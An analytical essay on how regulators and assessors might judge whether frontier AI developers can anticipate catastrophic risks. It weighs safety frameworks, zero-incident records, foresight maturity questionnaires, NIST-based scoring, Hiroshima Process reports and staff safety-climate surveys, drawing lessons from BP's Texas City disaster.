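# Assessing how well AI developers anticipate catastrophic risks

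## What is being assessed and why it is hard to measure

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure, or could act outside human control. Older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible. Developers therefore have to identify these risks before they cause harm.

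Anticipatory capacity is an organisation's ability to notice possible future harms, analyse them and act on the analysis in time. It lies in the company's people, routines and decision-making. Regulators, insurers and the public have reason to ask whether a developer has it, but none of them can measure it directly.

### Noticing, analysing, acting

Noticing means finding possible harms before they happen. Part of the work is horizon scanning, which the UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* defines as a systematic examination of information to identify threats, emerging issues and opportunities. Governments do this routinely. For an AI developer, the harder part is finding unknown risks, the kinds of harm it does not yet track. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends open-ended red teaming,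 in which testers probe a model for dangers without keeping to categories chosen in advance. As an example, it says testers might find a risk from long context, the ability to take in a lot of text at once. A model that learned nothing dangerous in training may still become dangerous through what a user gives it to read.

Risk analysis starts with risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model's capability could lead to harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which trace an initial failure forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which trace a disaster back to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues want developers to break AI scenarios into similar measurable steps. For instance, a panel of experts might estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to master before a criminal group's odds of getting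 malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. The developer can then test models on that task, and a pass would indicate that the model could raise the group's odds by about the amount the experts estimated.

Acting means changing course when the analysis shows it is necessary. In the same scheme, the developer sets danger thresholds in advance and pairs each with a threshold that the safeguards must meet. If a model reaches a danger threshold and its safeguards cannot meet the matching one, development stops until they do.

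Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman drew a similar division in earlier management research. They argued that many damaging surprises are foreseeable and that preventing them takes recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, according to West's summary in *Best In Brief*. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman said that when leaders ask themselves whether they failed to notice or noticed and did nothing, the answer is "often somewhere in the middle". The abilities are therefore hard to tell apart in practice, but they are still worth separating because a company can have any two of them and fail because it lacks the third.

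Suppose a hypothetical developer's new model can read several thousand pages at once. The model has nothing useful to offer a would-be weapon-maker from memory, but it can troubleshoot competently when given a stack of laboratory papers.

Suppose the company has good risk modellers and a chief executive who would readily cancel a launch, but its testers only work through a standard list of exam questions. Nobody tries the papers, so the model passes and everyone makes sensible decisions based on a wrong picture of the risk. If the company instead has a curious tester who tries the papers but no modellers, management takes the finding seriously and blocks the names of dangerous pathogens. Modellers would have worked through the steps and found that the danger lay in the troubleshooting, which doesn't need the names. If the company has both the tester and the modellers but no chief executive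 willing to cancel a launch, it may receive their memo with a sound estimate nine days before launch and still go ahead.

From outside, all three versions of the company look alike. Each releases the model, and most likely nothing terrible happens that year.

The version with the memo has a close counterpart in the oil industry. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, found that audits and studies BP had commissioned from 2002 onwards had revealed serious safety problems. One study in 2002 reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site accident". A safety plan for 2005 listed someone being killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months as a key risk. Executives in London saw the audits. BP spent some additional money,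 but it did not address the core problems, and in 2004 its executives challenged their refineries to cut another 25% from their budgets. It is hard to fault how BP identified the danger, or much of its analysis.

Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government did prepare for a pandemic. But its preparations did not allow for people who spread a disease without symptoms, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) blames that gap for an ineffective response to COVID-19. An assessor who checked only whether the register included pandemics would have missed the gap.

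### Safe models, written policies and the ability itself

Much of what outsiders can learn about a developer concerns its models. A test may show that a particular model cannot help with a cyberattack, but the result applies only to that model, used with the tools the testers had. The model may have passed because the company foresaw a danger and dealt with it, or because the model was too weak to do harm. Only the first explanation gives any reassurance about the next model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes the organisational view, starting from the processes by which companies find, assess and reduce risks rather than from a fixed list of risks.

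The closest public description of those processes is a developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework names a few kinds of danger, defines risk tiers (levels of dangerous capability or risk that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them) and sets out who decides what. Some developers already had such policies when the UK government announced, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, that 16 companies had pledged to publish them. More companies signed later. The pledge, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the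 extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below them.

The pledge was voluntary. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks and six signatories that had not delivered one. Since then, developers have gained legal reasons to publish. A company can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

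A framework sets out what a developer promises to do, but the developer may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Conversely, a company with careful internal habits and a thin public document would look worse than it is. Even a promise that the company keeps may be a poor one, since a developer can define a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch anything. Frameworks are useful evidence, and researchers have scored them in detail, but a score rates the document, and readers still have to infer from it how the company behaves.

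### What a clean record is worth

Assessors could look at results instead of documents, but the fact that no frontier developer has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the frameworks describe does not by itself show that they are managing the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives medicine's standard answer to this kind of reasoning, for surgeons who report complication rates of zero. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n.

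The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose that every developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this comes very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

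Six AI developers working for five years make 30 developer-years. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/30, or 10% per developer (the exact formula gives 9.5%). Five years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a rate close to 10%, at which the six developers together would cause one about every 20 months on average. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years for the same six companies.

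A clean record is even less useful for telling companies apart. A careless developer with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would have a 95.1% chance of a clean record after five years, and a careful one with a 0.1% yearly chance would have a 99.5% chance. Although the first is ten times as dangerous, five clean years shift the odds that a given developer is the careful one by less than 5%. A single catastrophe would not give a precise estimate of the risk either, because one in 30 developer-years is consistent with yearly rates from about 0.1% to 19%.

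Aviation states its tolerance for catastrophic failure as a rate. Campos and colleagues cite the US standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets this standard, using only a record with no such failures, would take about three billion flight hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

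The calculation also makes developers' records look better than they should, because it treats all years as alike. Years in which models were too weak to cause a catastrophe count toward n but provide no information about models that could cause one. A record can also look clean because nobody noticed an incident, such as the theft of a model. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, advises asking, whenever a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

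The 10% figure is the highest risk that the record alone cannot rule out, and the true risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no events have been observed, analysts should use all the other information they have, and warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people base decisions on it. A surgeon, for example, might use the complication rate of a similar operation. Less information of this kind exists for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) observes that many of the potential harms have neither happened nor been "meaningfully imagined", so nobody can even list the events whose probability is in question. Assessors are left with information about the companies themselves.

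### Proxies, and two questions to ask of them

Assessors therefore use proxies, which they can observe now and hope will correlate with the ability to anticipate catastrophic risks. For AI developers, the candidates include maturity levels from questionnaires, staff surveys, ratings of frameworks, past forecasts, the handling of earlier incidents, and audits of the kind that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes. All of these are easier to observe than a catastrophe rate, as was the proxy BP used.

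BP's executives relied heavily on injury statistics, and the company's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this gave BP a misleading picture of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents have different causes from an overfilled tower of flammable liquid, so a refinery can get better at preventing such injuries while its process safety gets worse. OSHA, the federal safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2012), the board's investigators reported that companies and regulators were still largely judging offshore safety by injury and fatality data before the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

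A proxy first has to track the ability itself, so that companies that do well on it actually notice more, analyse better or act sooner. Plausibility isn't enough, since the injury rate at Texas City was plausible too. The shortage of catastrophes makes proxies necessary but also hard to test, so an assessor has to check them against something that happens more often. At Texas City, the drum that released the fatal vapour had released flammable vapour on eight known earlier occasions, and the refinery had investigated three of them. Anyone who had compared the injury rate with that record before 2005 could have seen that the two did not agree. For AI developers, the more frequent events might be forecasts that came true or failed, or small incidents that a company caught or missed. Without a check of this kind, an assessor is only guessing that a proxy tracks the ability, even if its scoring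 is detailed.

The other question is how far the evidence rests on self-report, which is evidence whose truth depends on what the assessed organisation says about itself. Independent evidence is what an outsider can gather or check without taking the organisation's word. A manager's answer to a questionnaire is pure self-report. A published framework is a mixture, because anyone can read what it promises, but usually only the company knows whether staff follow it. The missing model card for Grok 4 was independent evidence, because anyone could see that it was missing. Self-report can mislead because a company that gains from a good assessment has reason to give flattering answers. A sincere company can also mislead, because its managers cannot report dangers they have overlooked.

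Some of the most important facts are very hard to get independently. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one of the developer's published thresholds, which is when action is supposed to begin.

Evidence can be independent without tracking the ability being assessed, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery. OSHA's inspectors, who were independent of BP, visited several times in the years before the explosion and did not identify the likelihood of a catastrophe, whereas the people BP had commissioned to examine the refinery did.

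## Maturity questionnaires for corporate foresight

Management researchers were trying to measure how well companies anticipate change long before frontier AI developers existed. Their field, corporate foresight, studies how firms spot changes in their surroundings, work out what they mean and respond. One common instrument is a maturity model, a scale of ordered levels that describes how developed an organisation's practices are. Someone at the firm answers a questionnaire, and an analyst converts the answers into a level, which serves as a proxy for the firm's ability. The German management scholar René Rohrbeck built one of these models and went on to compare firms' scores with their performance seven years later.

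### From case studies to a questionnaire

The model comes from Rohrbeck's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Berlin. *Corporate Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2011) collects practices from 19 multinational companies and divides the ability to respond to outside change into 20 building blocks, grouped under information usage, method sophistication, people and networks, organisation, and culture. Deutsche Telekom's research laboratories funded the work and were also one of the organisations studied. Earlier studies had relied mainly on the employees who produced foresight work and, as Martin Möhrle explains in one of the book's forewords, had systematically overestimated its effect. Rohrbeck therefore interviewed 42 people who used the results.

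To test whether foresight pays, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, compared the maturity of each firm's practices with the firm's need for them. They regrouped the older model's material into three steps. Perceiving means picking up signals of change, ideally before competitors do. Prospecting means making sense of the signals, for instance with scenarios, and choosing a course of action. Probing means trying that course out through prototypes, research projects or new ventures. A manager answers 14 items on perceiving, 9 on prospecting and 12 on probing, each on a five-point scale. Typical statements are that the firm scans its political environment, that people frequently challenge basic assumptions, and that foresight work has links to R&D. (The published appendix lists 36 questions instead of 35. The extra one is probably an open question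 about obstacles, which nobody could answer on a five-point scale.)

The steps resemble noticing, analysing and acting, but the match between probing and acting is the weakest. Six of the twelve probing items concern links between foresight work and other functions, such as marketing or strategic controlling. Two more, on whether every employee is responsible for detecting weak signals and whether incentives reward scanning, are about noticing. None of the twelve covers whether a finding ever changed a decision, so a developer could get full marks for probing without ever having delayed a release. BP also had links between functions, since its audits of Texas City reached executives in London.

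### Maturity, need and the four states

The analyst averages the answers within each of the three steps and converts each average into a level. An average below 2 gives level 1, from 2 to just under 3 gives level 2, from 3 to just under 4 gives level 3, and 4 or more gives level 4. The firm's overall maturity is the lowest of its three levels, on the reasoning that the weakest step limits the whole process.

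How much maturity a firm needs depends on its surroundings. Rohrbeck and Kum compare this to reflexes, which matter more in table tennis than in chess. They took the idea from George Day and Paul Schoemaker, who write about "peripheral vision", a company's awareness of what is happening at the edges of its business. Day and Schoemaker's *Scanning the periphery* (2005) includes a short quiz, meant for each member of the senior management team, that assesses how much peripheral vision a company needs and how much it has. In one item of their survey work, respondents rated the leadership's attitude on a scale from myopic to actively curious. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are You a ‘Vigilant Leader’?*, 23% chose a 6 or 7, at the curious end, and 25% chose a 1 or 2.

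Rohrbeck and Kum measure a firm's need for foresight with a shortened, ten-item version of Day and Schoemaker's scales. Four items measure the complexity of the environment, such as the number of competitors and the weight of government decisions. Six measure its volatility, including how well people in the industry can forecast the speed and direction of technological change. The firm's need is the higher of the two resulting levels, because an average can understate it. For example, a car manufacturer facing the switch to electric vehicles has few competitors and knows them all, so its complexity is at level 1, but its volatility may be at level 4. An average would put its need at 2, which is far too low for a firm whose main product may become obsolete.

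Each firm falls into one of four states, depending on how its maturity compares with its need. A firm is vigilant if the two levels match and neurotic if its maturity exceeds its need. It is vulnerable if its maturity is one level below its need, and in danger if it is two or more levels below.

Take a firm that averages 3.6 on perceiving, 3.1 on prospecting and 1.8 on probing. Its levels are 3, 3 and 1, so its overall maturity is 1. Against a need of 4, the firm is in danger. A plain average of the three scores would be about 2.8, which is level 2. That still leaves the firm two levels short of 4, so in this case the choice of rule changes the level and leaves the state alone. At every lower need it changes the state as well:

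| Need | State if the weakest step counts (maturity 1) | State if the average counts (maturity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | In danger | In danger |
| 3 | In danger | Vulnerable |
| 2 | Vulnerable | Vigilant |
| 1 | Vigilant | Neurotic |

Nokia's history is a good argument for scoring a company by its weakest step rather than by an average. The preface to Rohrbeck's 2011 book still presented Nokia as a company that could repeatedly reinvent itself. *Translating foresight insights into action* (Kemppainen, 2026), a master's thesis on large Finnish companies, recounts later research which found that Nokia identified the rise of smartphones and touchscreens early and knew about the iPhone a year before its launch, but did not respond adequately and lost its lead. Better scanning would not have saved it. Averaging would have raised Nokia's score for seeing the threat, just as it would raise the score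 of the hypothetical developer that launches despite its staff's memo.

The weakest-link rule also magnifies errors in the answers. Suppose all three steps are truly at level 3, and each score has an independent one-in-five chance of coming out a level too low. The overall level will then be too low in 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of cases. Need is set by the higher of two scores, so errors tend to push it up. If each score has a one-in-five chance of coming out a level too high, need will be too high 36% of the time. Random error alone would therefore make firms look less prepared than they are. The cut-offs between levels magnify errors further. In the example, if the manager raised just two or three of the twelve probing answers by one point each, the whole firm would move from level 1 to level 2.

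The chain comparison is also not quite right for perceiving, because people outside the firm can sometimes supply that link. Independent researchers can find a dangerous capability in a released model and report it, so a developer that is poor at perceiving may still learn of the danger, though later than it should. Outsiders can much less easily make up for managers who don't act.

### What had happened to the firms by 2015

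Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms to take part in autumn 2008. They received 135 replies and discarded 52 as incomplete or inconsistent, leaving 83 firms. All were European multinationals that had yearly revenues above €100 million and already practised some corporate foresight. Even so, 71% reached only level 1 or 2 in maturity, while 62% had a strong or very strong need for foresight. By the matching rule, 36% of the firms were vigilant, 16% were neurotic, and 48% were vulnerable or in danger.

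Seven years later, the researchers found profit figures for 70 of the firms and market values for the 42 that were listed on a stock market. Because some industries are more profitable than others, they ranked each firm within its own industry, calling the top fifth outperformers and the bottom fifth underperformers. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the outperformers in profitability and 24% of the underperformers. No neurotic firm or firm in danger was among the outperformers. On average, vigilant firms had a profitability of 16%, compared with 12% for the whole sample, and their market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25%.

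Rohrbeck and Kum checked whether good management in general could explain both good foresight and good profits by comparing firms' preparedness in 2008 with their profits in the same year. If it did, the better-prepared firms should already have been more profitable. Instead, the outperformers of 2008 were on average less well prepared than the underperformers. The researchers suggest that firms that were doing well saw little reason to prepare. This is the study's best result, because it makes the simplest rival explanation much less likely.

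This does not rule out every other explanation. A firm in trouble may bring in new managers who set up a foresight unit and cut costs in the same year, and either change could explain its later recovery. The reversal also weakens another of the study's tests, which tracked how firms moved between the performance groups. Among the vigilant firms, 40% moved up and one firm (5%) moved down, while 9% of the other firms moved up. But if the vigilant firms started lower, they had more room to rise, and some would have risen anyway, since unusually bad years tend to be followed by ordinary ones. That tendency would bring them back towards the middle of their industry but not carry them past their rivals, so it cannot explain why vigilant firms made up most of the outperformers in 2015.

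### How much weight the result can bear

Rohrbeck and Kum call preparedness a "powerful predictor" of later success, but instead of using a conventional test of statistical significance, they counted any percentage difference above 15% as significant. That threshold is very low for groups this small. They describe ten vigilant outperformers, and if those ten firms made up 63% of the group, there were about 16 outperformers. Between two groups of that size, luck alone would produce a gap of more than 15 percentage points roughly a third of the time.

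The actual gap was 39 points, which is harder to attribute to luck. Suppose there were 17 underperformers, four of them vigilant, which fits the published 24%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, then gives a p-value of about 0.04. If preparedness had nothing to do with later profits, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% threshold. If one of the ten vigilant outperformers had been in a different state, the p-value would have been about 0.08, and two or three answers on a questionnaire can be enough to move a firm from one state to another. The researchers also ran several comparisons on two measures of success, which made it more likely that at least one would pass the threshold by chance.

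The researchers also used interviews and public sources to examine how foresight might have caused success at individual firms, but they chose only firms that had followed the predicted pattern. One, a chemicals supplier that earned 40% of its revenue from graphite electrodes, failed to foresee that these would become a cheap commodity and dropped from outperformer to underperformer. Such cases make the mechanism believable, but the vigilant firm that dropped and the poorly prepared firms that rose would have tested it harder.

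For each firm, a single manager answered the questions on both parts of preparedness, maturity and need. The researchers had phoned to find someone who knew about corporate foresight, and in many firms that person probably worked on it. Möhrle's foreword warns about this kind of informant. Overrating does limited damage in this study, because a manager who overrated his firm in 2008 could not raise its 2015 profits by doing so, and haphazard overrating would tend to obscure a real link between preparedness and profits more than create a false one. Managers also had little reason to overrate their firms, since their reward for taking part was a benchmarking report on their own firm. An AI developer that fills in the same questionnaire for a regulator has plenty of reason to overrate itself, so even a scale that worked in 2008 might stop working once something depended on the score.

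Thirteen of the 83 firms dropped out of the profit analysis, and 41 dropped out of the analysis of market value. Some were never publicly listed, but others may have gone bankrupt or merged with a rival. Those are among the outcomes foresight is supposed to influence most, so leaving out those firms could bias the result in either direction. The starting date also affects the result, because share prices crashed in 2008 and a firm's growth since then depends partly on how far its shares had already fallen.

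Both authors had a professional interest in foresight. Kum was a manager at Deloitte, where he helped companies set up trend scouting and scenario analysis. Rohrbeck Heger, a consultancy that bears Rohrbeck's name, offers maturity assessments based on the model. Its *Benchmarking Future Preparedness* describes one for a photonics supplier with about 1,500 employees. The method is better than the 2008 survey in one respect, because the consultants questioned people at every level from board members to technical experts. They identified a need for more foresight work, and the supplier then kept working with them to build a system for tracking new technologies and markets. The 2018 result could still be correct, but these interests are a reason to want it replicated by someone who doesn't sell foresight services.

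Nobody seems to have published one. Later studies have mostly borrowed the vocabulary but examined different questions. Wach, Schwarz and von Held (2025), in *Corporate foresight for the benefit of corporates' innovation climate*, studied 147 senior managers and found that strong perceiving and prospecting, especially prospecting, were associated with a better climate for innovation. This gives some support for separating the steps, but a good climate doesn't show that a company has averted threats. Kemppainen interviewed representatives of four Finnish companies and two outside experts, and found that the ability to challenge existing assumptions mattered at every step. In research on 118 companies, Day and Schoemaker concluded that the most vigilant ones differed in how systematically they decided where to look, rather than in their tools and methods. If so, a high score for sophisticated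 methods may be a poor indicator of vigilance.

Later accounts overstate the original result. Rohrbeck (2019), in *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, said that it applies to Danish companies of all sizes, although the sample contained no firm with revenues below €100 million. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes a study of "close to 90" firms, but the profit figures cover 70 and the market values 42. The World Economic Forum (2025) also reports on a survey of 400 senior executives about the state of foresight in their companies, but executives' descriptions of their own practices can't show whether the practices work. Testing that requires checking the companies' performance years later, as Rohrbeck and Kum did.

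### Profit and avoided harm

Even a flawless repetition of the study would have limited bearing on catastrophic risk, because it measured success by profit and market value. Foresight helped the ten vigilant outperformers find things to sell, such as sugar-free chocolate, mobile wallets and car-sharing, but none of their stories is about preventing an accident. A developer that foresaw the demand for AI agents and released one before its rivals would count as a success on this measure, even if it had skipped safety tests to do so.

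Counting unpleasant surprises would come closer to measuring foresight than a maturity questionnaire does. In a survey of 140 corporate strategists cited in MIT Sloan Management Review, two-thirds admitted that as many as three high-impact competitive events had surprised their organisations in the previous five years. Researchers could score companies on a questionnaire first and count such surprises afterwards. For AI developers, they might count dangerous capabilities discovered only after a model's release.

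The neurotic state is the hardest part of the model to apply to AI developers. A commercial firm can plausibly have too much foresight, since managers who focus on the distant future may neglect their current business. Neurotic firms had the worst growth in market value, at minus 6%, but that figure rests on about seven companies if they made up the same share of the listed firms as of the whole sample. It is also unclear why they did badly. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest a lack of persistence or poor execution. In his 2019 summary, Rohrbeck attributes nearly opposite faults to neurotic companies, first describing them as reacting to the market without a long-term perspective and then saying that they may have focused too much on the future.

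Most of the loss from a catastrophe falls on people outside the firm, so foresight work that is excessive for shareholders can still be worthwhile for society. For example, a developer worth $5 billion might be able to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.10% to 0.08% by spending an extra $10 million a year on foresight. The expected saving to society is 0.02% of $100 billion, or $20 million a year, which is twice the cost of the work. The shareholders can lose no more than the $5 billion their company is worth, so their expected saving is only $1 million a year, a tenth of the cost.

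The need score's ten items cover topics such as competitors, governments, financial markets and technology, but not how much damage the firm's own products or plants could do. A chemical plant with a handful of familiar competitors in a slow-changing market might have a need score of 1. If it built an excellent system for anticipating explosions, the model would class it as "neurotic".

The worry behind the label is partly justified. A safety team that raises a hundred alarms a month will teach its managers to ignore them, and time spent on far-fetched scenarios leaves less for likelier ones. These are reasons to choose carefully what to look for, but they don't imply that a company facing a possible catastrophe should look less.

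A frontier AI developer would seldom get the label anyway. Its managers would probably rate technological change as very hard to forecast and the company as highly exposed to it, which could easily put its need at 4. Maturity also stops at 4, so the company's maturity could then never exceed its need. Because need is capped, a perfume maker facing fickle customers and a volatile economy could also have a need of 4, and if it gave the same answers about maturity as the AI developer, the two would be rated equally vigilant.

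## Self-assessment and staff surveys in risk management

Rohrbeck's questionnaire is about commercial foresight, but risk managers have instruments that focus on harm. Some are also maturity scales, adapted to AI. Others are surveys of the workforce instead of one manager. The surveys are better tested, because researchers have compared their results with later medical errors, injuries and reactor shutdowns.

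### From statements to a score

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary catalogue of good practice, from studying a system's possible effects to monitoring it after release. The framework doesn't include a way to measure how well a company is doing, so *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a questionnaire of 60 statements under nine topics. A typical statement is that the company regularly evaluates and documents security issues related to its AI systems.

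An evaluator rates each statement low, medium or high on three metrics. Coverage is the share of the relevant NIST recommendations that the company's work addresses. Robustness is whether the work is regular, company-wide, properly staffed and funded, and able to adapt when circumstances change. Input diversity is how many kinds of people, inside and outside the company, contribute to the work. A low rating is worth one point, a medium two and a high three, and the evaluator converts the total to a score from 1 to 5.

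| Points | Score | Combinations of ratings that give it (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 | 9 |
| 6–7 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |

Because the points are added together, a strength can make up for a weakness. A developer whose security testing is rigorous and draws on many outside experts, but skips most of the dangers on NIST's list, is rated high, high and low. That makes 7 points and a score of 3. A developer that is middling on all three metrics also scores 3. Under Rohrbeck and Kum's weakest-link rule, the two developers would have been rated differently. Even a high rating for coverage only means the company has worked through NIST's list, which may leave out the unknown risks.

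The evaluator then averages the scores by subject, such as privacy or security, or by the four parts of the NIST framework: Map (learning about risks), Measure (assessing them), Manage (reducing them) and Govern (policies and organisation). Map, Measure and Manage roughly correspond to noticing, analysing and acting, so separate scores can be more informative than a single total. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a company with a high Govern score and low scores elsewhere may have policies that it largely fails to implement. If Govern and Manage are high but Map and Measure are low, the company may be acting on a poor understanding of its risks.

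The evaluator must also give evidence for each score, and distinguish a lack of evidence that the company does something from evidence that it doesn't. This is an improvement on ticking a box from 1 to 5, but the evidence may include the evaluator's own experience inside the company, which no outsider can check. Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how evaluators apply the guidelines. They tried the model out with startup leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, but did not test whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. The score is designed to measure processes, and they warn that a company could appear mature while still performing poorly.

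They have reason to worry about appearances. An earlier analysis they cite found that 76% of large companies reported making AI ethics commitments, employing AI ethics staff or engaging in thought leadership in 2022. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents, which is about the cheapest way for a company to notice that something has gone wrong.

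### What developers told the Hiroshima Process

Several frontier developers have described their own risk practices through the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 governments launched the process in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme's questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

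The first review, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), draws on submissions from 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OECD (2025) said when announcing it that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Many reported increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

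That summary is encouraging, but it is based on what the organisations wrote about themselves. A developer could truthfully report adversarial testing even if it ignored everything the testers found. The reports are also difficult to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that they varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was unstructured, so a short answer may reflect limited practice or just a brief writer. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a participant does not endorse or certify it.

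The reporting exercise may help the companies more than it helps outsiders. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participants found that the exercise helped with internal coordination and capacity-building. This is plausible because a company that has to write down how it handles incidents may discover that two departments understand the process differently. The OECD also encourages annual updates, which would at least let readers notice when a company drops an earlier claim.

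### Asking the workforce

A maturity score or a Hiroshima report depends heavily on who writes it. Researchers in hazardous industries often survey the workforce instead. They use the term "safety climate" for employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices, and "safety culture" for the shared beliefs and habits behind these. The international inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident introduced the term "safety culture" to the nuclear industry.

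*The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) is one of the shortest of these surveys, with nine items for hospital nurses. The items are based on case studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with very few errors, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants. Nurses say how far their unit talks about mistakes and ways to learn from them, spends time identifying activities that must not go wrong, and discusses what to look out for when one shift hands over to the next. These items come close to describing how a unit notices possible problems, and they concern things that nurses see colleagues do, or fail to do, every week.

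Vogus and Sutcliffe sent the questionnaire to 3,298 nurses in 13 American Catholic hospitals, and 1,685 of them, in 125 units, replied. Their data make it possible to calculate how much an assessor gains by asking many people. Let ρ be the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between units. The reliability of a unit's average over k nurses is then

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

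Reliability runs from 0, where the average can't distinguish one unit from another, to 1, where it distinguishes them perfectly. Vogus and Sutcliffe found a ρ of 0.20, so one nurse's answer has a reliability of only 0.20. Averaging twelve nurses' answers raises this to 0.75, close to the 0.74 they report for their units. Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed one manager per firm. A well-placed manager may be more reliable than the average nurse, but this can't be checked with only one answer per firm.

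The nuclear industry needed more respondents per site than hospitals needed per unit. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed an online survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear power plants in the United States. The survey's organisers randomly selected about 100 people per site from personnel lists, so plant managers could not choose the respondents. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The published analysis of variance implies a ρ of only about 0.06, because the sites resembled one another much more than the hospital units did. As a result, it took all 46 answers per site to reach a reliability of about 0.73.

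High reliability in a staff survey shows only that colleagues agree. A whole workforce can overlook the same risks, so only a comparison with later events can show whether the staff's judgments are accurate.

### How the scores compared with later events

Ten of the hospitals supplied safety records for 94 of the units, which reported 1,068 medication errors and 794 patient falls. Units with higher scores reported fewer of both in the six months after the survey. A follow-up paper, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, estimates the size of the effect on medication errors for 78 units. Its Poisson regression gives a coefficient of −0.34 for the survey score, after adjustment for differences such as unit size, unit type and staffing. Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, a unit scoring one point higher on the seven-point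 survey scale would have e^(−0.34), or 71%, as many reported errors.

A full point is a very large difference here, because most units had similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. A unit one standard deviation above average would have had about 11% fewer reported errors (95% confidence interval about 3% to 19%), or roughly one fewer in six months. Both papers draw on questionnaires from the same hospital system in the same months, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

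The study also counted only reported errors, and Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier work in which reporting systems caught only 5 to 15% of medication errors. If two units each make 100 errors, one may report 5 and the other 15, a difference far larger than the 11%. They reply that units with more reported errors also did worse on other measures, including safety ratings by the units' own managers, and that they would expect the opposite if good units simply reported more. That is a fair point, but in their own regression, units where nurses trusted their manager more reported more errors, other things being equal. One obvious explanation is that those nurses were less afraid to report them.

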